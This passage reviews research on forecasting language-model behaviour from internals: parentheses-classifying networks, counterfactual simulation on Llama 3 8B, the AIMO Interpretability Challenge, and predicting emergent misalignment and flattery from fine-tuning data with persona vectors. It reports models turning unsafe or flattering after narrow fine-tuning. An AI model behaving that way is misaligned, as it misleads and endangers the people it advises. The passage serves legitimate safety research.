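The nesting rule also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, where o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing parentheses up to that position. The string `)(` has one parenthesis of each kind, but the closing one comes first, so a network that only compares the totals labels it true and a network that checks nesting labels it false.

All the networks labeled at least 99 percent of familiar strings correctly. On 1,000 unfamiliar strings like )(, 66 networks answered "true" every time, as the counting rule requires, and 28 answered "false" at least 90 percent of the time. Another 18 used a cruder rule and answered "true" whenever the string began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones, so no test on familiar strings would have revealed it. Li and colleagues think the rule was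 left over from early training.

To forecast which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention only on familiar strings. The network classifies each string at a marker after the last parenthesis, where each attention head gives every earlier position a weight. In the string `()))`, the third and fourth positions violate the nesting condition. A head with weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would separate them from the others, and so would a head with the opposite pattern. They call a head hierarchical if it separates the two kinds of position in at least 80 percent of the strings that contain both.

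Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head labeled most unfamiliar strings by nesting. About a third of the networks that followed nesting had no such head. The researchers then compared three predictors on networks they had held out, using AUROC:

| Predictor | New networks, familiar training settings | New networks, new training settings |
|---|---|---|
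| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings are the number of layers, the number of heads and the strength of a penalty on large weights. Someone who has seen how other networks with the same settings turned out can forecast a new one's behavior without looking inside it. For a new combination of settings, those earlier results are almost useless, but the attention patterns still help. General statistics, such as the largest weight, predicted behavior as well as the hierarchical heads did, so the forecast didn't depend on the researchers' insight into parentheses.

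A second experiment tested 79 language models trained to turn statements into questions. Their settings could not help predict their behavior, because the models differed essentially only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front begins with "Doesn't", and one that follows English grammar begins with "Does". The two rules gave the same result on every training example. Attention heads that attended to the main clause's auxiliary on familiar sentences predicted whether a model would follow the grammatical rule, with an AUROC of 0.76.

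### Removing the attention patterns

Li and colleagues next forced every head in the parentheses networks to spread its attention evenly. If the networks needed hierarchical heads to check nesting, this change should have left them unable to check it.

The result depended on the type of head. Some heads always gave more weight to violations, and networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the change. Other heads, which the researchers call sign-matching, gave more weight to violations only when the last position was a violation. Networks with sign-matching heads followed the rule more once the pattern was gone. Across networks, the sign-matching pattern was correlated with following the rule, even though it made each of these networks follow it less.

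This contrast appeared when the researchers sorted heads by what they do on unfamiliar strings, where a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favoring violations. But when they sorted heads by their behavior on familiar strings, as the forecast does, removing the patterns tended to weaken nesting for both types. The question-forming models are a clearer example of a signal that predicts behavior without causing it. Removing the predictive heads from those models changed how often they followed the grammatical rule by less than one percentage point on average.

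### Forecasting mistakes from the algorithm a model uses

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that a signal's value for forecasting depends a good deal on whether the model uses it. They forecast whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly when a familiar task came in an unfamiliar form. In one task, the prompt gives a price range and an item's price, and the model has to determine whether the price falls within the range. Its accuracy fell from 96 to 91 percent when the researchers changed the currency format.

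Earlier research had proposed an algorithm for this task: compare the price with the lower limit, compare it with the upper limit, and answer "yes" if it passes both checks. Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search, the method that did best in MIB, to find where the model stores such intermediate results. Their main forecasting method, counterfactual simulation, then tests whether the model still computes them:

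1. Run the model on a new prompt, such as one with limits of 5 and 10 lira and an item at 12. Record the activations that should store the result of the upper-limit check, which here is a failure.
2. Copy these activations into runs on dollar prompts that the model answers correctly. If the item in a dollar prompt was within the range, the answer should now change from "yes" to "no".
3. Count how many of the runs give the answer that the algorithm implies.

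With k runs, the score is

f = (1/k) Σ_i 1[answer in run i = answer the algorithm implies]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. A high score forecasts a correct answer to the lira question. The second method, value probing, is cheaper. It trains a classifier to read the intermediate result from the located activations on prompts that the model gets right, and it forecasts a mistake when the classifier is unsure about a new prompt. Neither method needs examples of the model's mistakes, which an ordinary probe for correctness does.

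The baselines were the model's confidence in its output and linear probes trained to predict correctness. Huang and colleagues altered each of five tasks in two ways and tested on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Four of the ten alterations gave these AUROCs:

| Task and alteration | Confidence | Probe at the last token | Same probe where the algorithm's results are stored | Counterfactual simulation |
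|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Which of two people received something, names in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Recalling a fact, different examples in the prompt | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, with a distracting passage | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten alterations, and its average AUROC was 13.84 percent higher than that of the earlier methods. Value probing usually did worse.

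Comparing the two probe columns is the fairest test of whether causal signals remain more predictive when the prompts are altered, since the probes differ only in location. Averaged over all ten alterations, the probes scored 0.78 at the algorithm's locations and 0.71 at the last token. Both had scored 0.955 on the original price prompts, so testing only on those prompts would not have shown the difference. Location made almost no difference on MMLU or on an instruction-following task.

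Huang and colleagues also found that the better they had located an intermediate result, the better it forecast whether the model's answer was correct. This directly supports the premise that real findings improve predictions. But some results in early layers strongly affected the answer and still forecast correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it gets the answer right.

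No baseline is a classifier that reads only the prompt, so these numbers don't show how much the activations help beyond the prompt's text. The method also needs an algorithm to start from. For MMLU, the researchers knew little more than that the questions are multiple choice. On unaltered questions, counterfactual simulation scored slightly below the model's own confidence (0.785 against 0.810).

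### Does a forecaster need the true mechanism?

The two papers seem to disagree because they forecast different things. Huang and colleagues predict which inputs one model will get right, while Li and colleagues predict which rule each of many networks has learned. An attention pattern can forecast the rule if training tends to produce the two together, even if the network doesn't use the pattern to compute the rule. This approach requires many similar networks whose behavior researchers already know, so it is hard to apply to frontier models, which nobody trains hundreds of times.

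A signal that the model doesn't use can still forecast its behavior, but the forecasts may fail when new conditions change the signal without changing the behavior. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the probes trained on activations outside the algorithm's variables averaged only 0.68 on altered prompts. The scores for Li and colleagues' forecasts also fell, from 0.85 to 0.73, when the training settings were new.

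A mechanism found on familiar inputs may not predict behavior on unfamiliar ones either. When Li and colleagues flattened the attention in their networks, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percent on average, but the effects on unfamiliar strings were substantial. The effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). The researchers suggest that the networks have backup circuits that work on familiar strings and fail on others. If so, an experiment on familiar inputs can miss a part of the network that matters later.

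A forecaster can succeed without identifying the model's true mechanism, but one that does identify it is more likely to stay accurate when the inputs change. The evidence for this advantage comes mostly from tasks whose algorithms researchers already knew.

### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition that asks for forecasts of this kind on much harder problems. It grew out of the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest for AI systems. Entrants receive an olympiad-level problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model would also succeed on altered versions. The alterations include rewording, renamed variables, irrelevant information, typos and a different real-world setting. Experts also make some problems unsolvable, and the model must then recognize that there is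 no solution.

Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, a report by one team of entrants, give the rule behind the published labels. If a₀ is the model's accuracy on the original problem and a_φ its accuracy on alterations of type φ, the largest drop is

Δ = max_φ (a₀ − a_φ)

The answer counts as robust if Δ is at most 0.10 and as spurious if Δ is at least 0.25. The organizers leave cases in between unlabeled. If a model always solves the original but solves it only 70 percent of the time with typos, its answer is labeled spurious, however well the model does on everything else.

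Entries are ranked by accuracy on a private test set, with a separate track for models below 10 billion parameters. Entrants may use activations, weights or output probabilities, so an entry could win with little interpretability. In the organizers' trials, a linear probe was right up to 58 percent of the time and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty during its reasoning up to 69 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Ishraq and colleagues found that the probe's 58 percent depended on picking the best layer. Its accuracy averaged 50.1 percent across layers, and was 55.2 percent when the layer was chosen without using the test cases.

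Their own entry forecasts robustness from difficulty. They trained linear probes on activations from 497 olympiad problems to predict how long Qwen3.5-4B would reason about each one, and called the easier problems robust. On the hidden validation cases, the entry got 10 of 14 right for the small models and 14 of 21 in the main track. Constant answers for each model got 9 and 12 right. On 34 labeled cases for small models, the entry got 28 right, compared with 24 for a rule based on problem length and 18 for constant answers. These samples are tiny, and the team had used the 34 cases to decide that easier problems should be treated as more robust. A predictor that used only word counts ranked those cases almost as well as the probe, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.88.

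An entry in the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* could do well by judging the problem and ignoring the model, because whenever two of the small models had a label for the same problem, the labels agreed (20 of 20 pairs). This raises a bigger doubt about what the challenge measures, since the organizers advertise it on its website as a test of which AI "truly understands the problem" and which is faking it.

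Ishraq and colleagues' probe also failed to forecast well on a different kind of input. On an easier set of math problems with labels for one model, its AUROC fell to 0.35, which means that the easier problems there tended to be *less* robust. The team attributes this to a difference in which alterations decided the labels. On the easier set, moving the problem to a different setting usually decided them, while on the competition problems an added premise that contradicted the rest most often did. Models are bad at noticing such premises. In a separate test, one of the small models, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, failed to flag the contradiction in any of 274 attempts.

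When the team steered Qwen along the probe's direction, the probe's readings in later layers changed but the length of the reasoning did not. They tried only one layer and one strength, so a different intervention might have changed the length.

Another candidate from the same team used the probabilities the model assigned to the least likely words in a problem. It was the best of twelve such statistics, with an AUROC of 0.87 on the labeled cases, but it got only 4 of the 14 hidden cases right.

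### Predicting what fine-tuning will do

Further training can also make past behavior a poor guide, because it changes the model itself. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as unsafe medical advice, can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. A developer would like to know whether a dataset will have this effect before training on it.

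Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, offer one way to forecast a model's later behavior. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as flattery. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract this vector automatically from a description of the trait. They prompt the model to write some responses that show the trait and others that don't, then subtract the average activation of the second group from that of the first.

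To forecast the effect of a dataset, researchers can compare its responses with those that the model would have written to the same prompts:

s = (1/n) Σ_i [a(x_i, y_i) − a(x_i, ŷ_i)] · v

Here x_i is a prompt, y_i is the response in the dataset, ŷ_i is the model's own response, a is the average activation over a response, and v is the persona vector scaled to length 1. If the dataset's responses average 3.0 along the flattery direction and the model's own average 1.2, the score is the difference, 1.8, which suggests training on the data would make the model more flattering.

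This only works if the direction keeps its meaning during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some evidence that it can, reporting that directions extracted early in a model's original training can still steer the finished chat model. Sometimes, though, researchers can't extract a direction at all. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of 53 traits, the usual procedure failed for "evil" on gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the evil examples.

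A more serious problem is that the same data can have different effects depending on the fine-tuning method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code. Low-rank fine-tuning, which limits how the weights can change, shifted the model's activations along the persona direction, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. The score s depends only on the data and the original model, so it is the same in both cases and can't predict this difference.

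*From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes simulating the training instead. The method runs the original model on the dataset, records activations at the last token of each example, and combines them into a single signature. It then adds the signature to the model's activations while the model answers test questions, and measures how often the unwanted behavior appears. This forecasts the behavior itself rather than a position along one chosen direction, but it also doesn't account for how the training will be done.

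Both methods need to beat forecasters that use no activations. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) provides a benchmark for this, with 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Forecasters estimate the probability that fine-tuning on a dataset will cause a statistically significant increase in a given kind of failure. The paper's own forecaster performs well above chance without access to the model that will be trained.

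Once training is over, the model's behavior on the training subject is another strong baseline. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers about one subject and tested them on others. If p is the share of unsafe answers on the training subject and q the share on another subject, the two approximately follow

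Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Suppose α is −1 and β is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would then give unsafe home-repair advice 16 percent of the time, and one that does so 84 percent of the time would reach 31 percent.

For each pair of subjects, one line fitted all five models well, with an R² of at least 0.9 in the 14 main comparisons. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate for unsafe answers (a median R² of 0.67) than for flattery (0.94). Some models clearly differed from the common pattern. With training on extreme sports and testing on medicine, for example, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

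Learning rate, training time and the usual penalties on large weights mostly moved models along the same line, but changing which layers were trained changed its slope. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on unsafe medical advice and tested them on home repair, the slope was 0.63 if they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 if they updated only the last three. A forecast based only on the dataset would miss this difference too.
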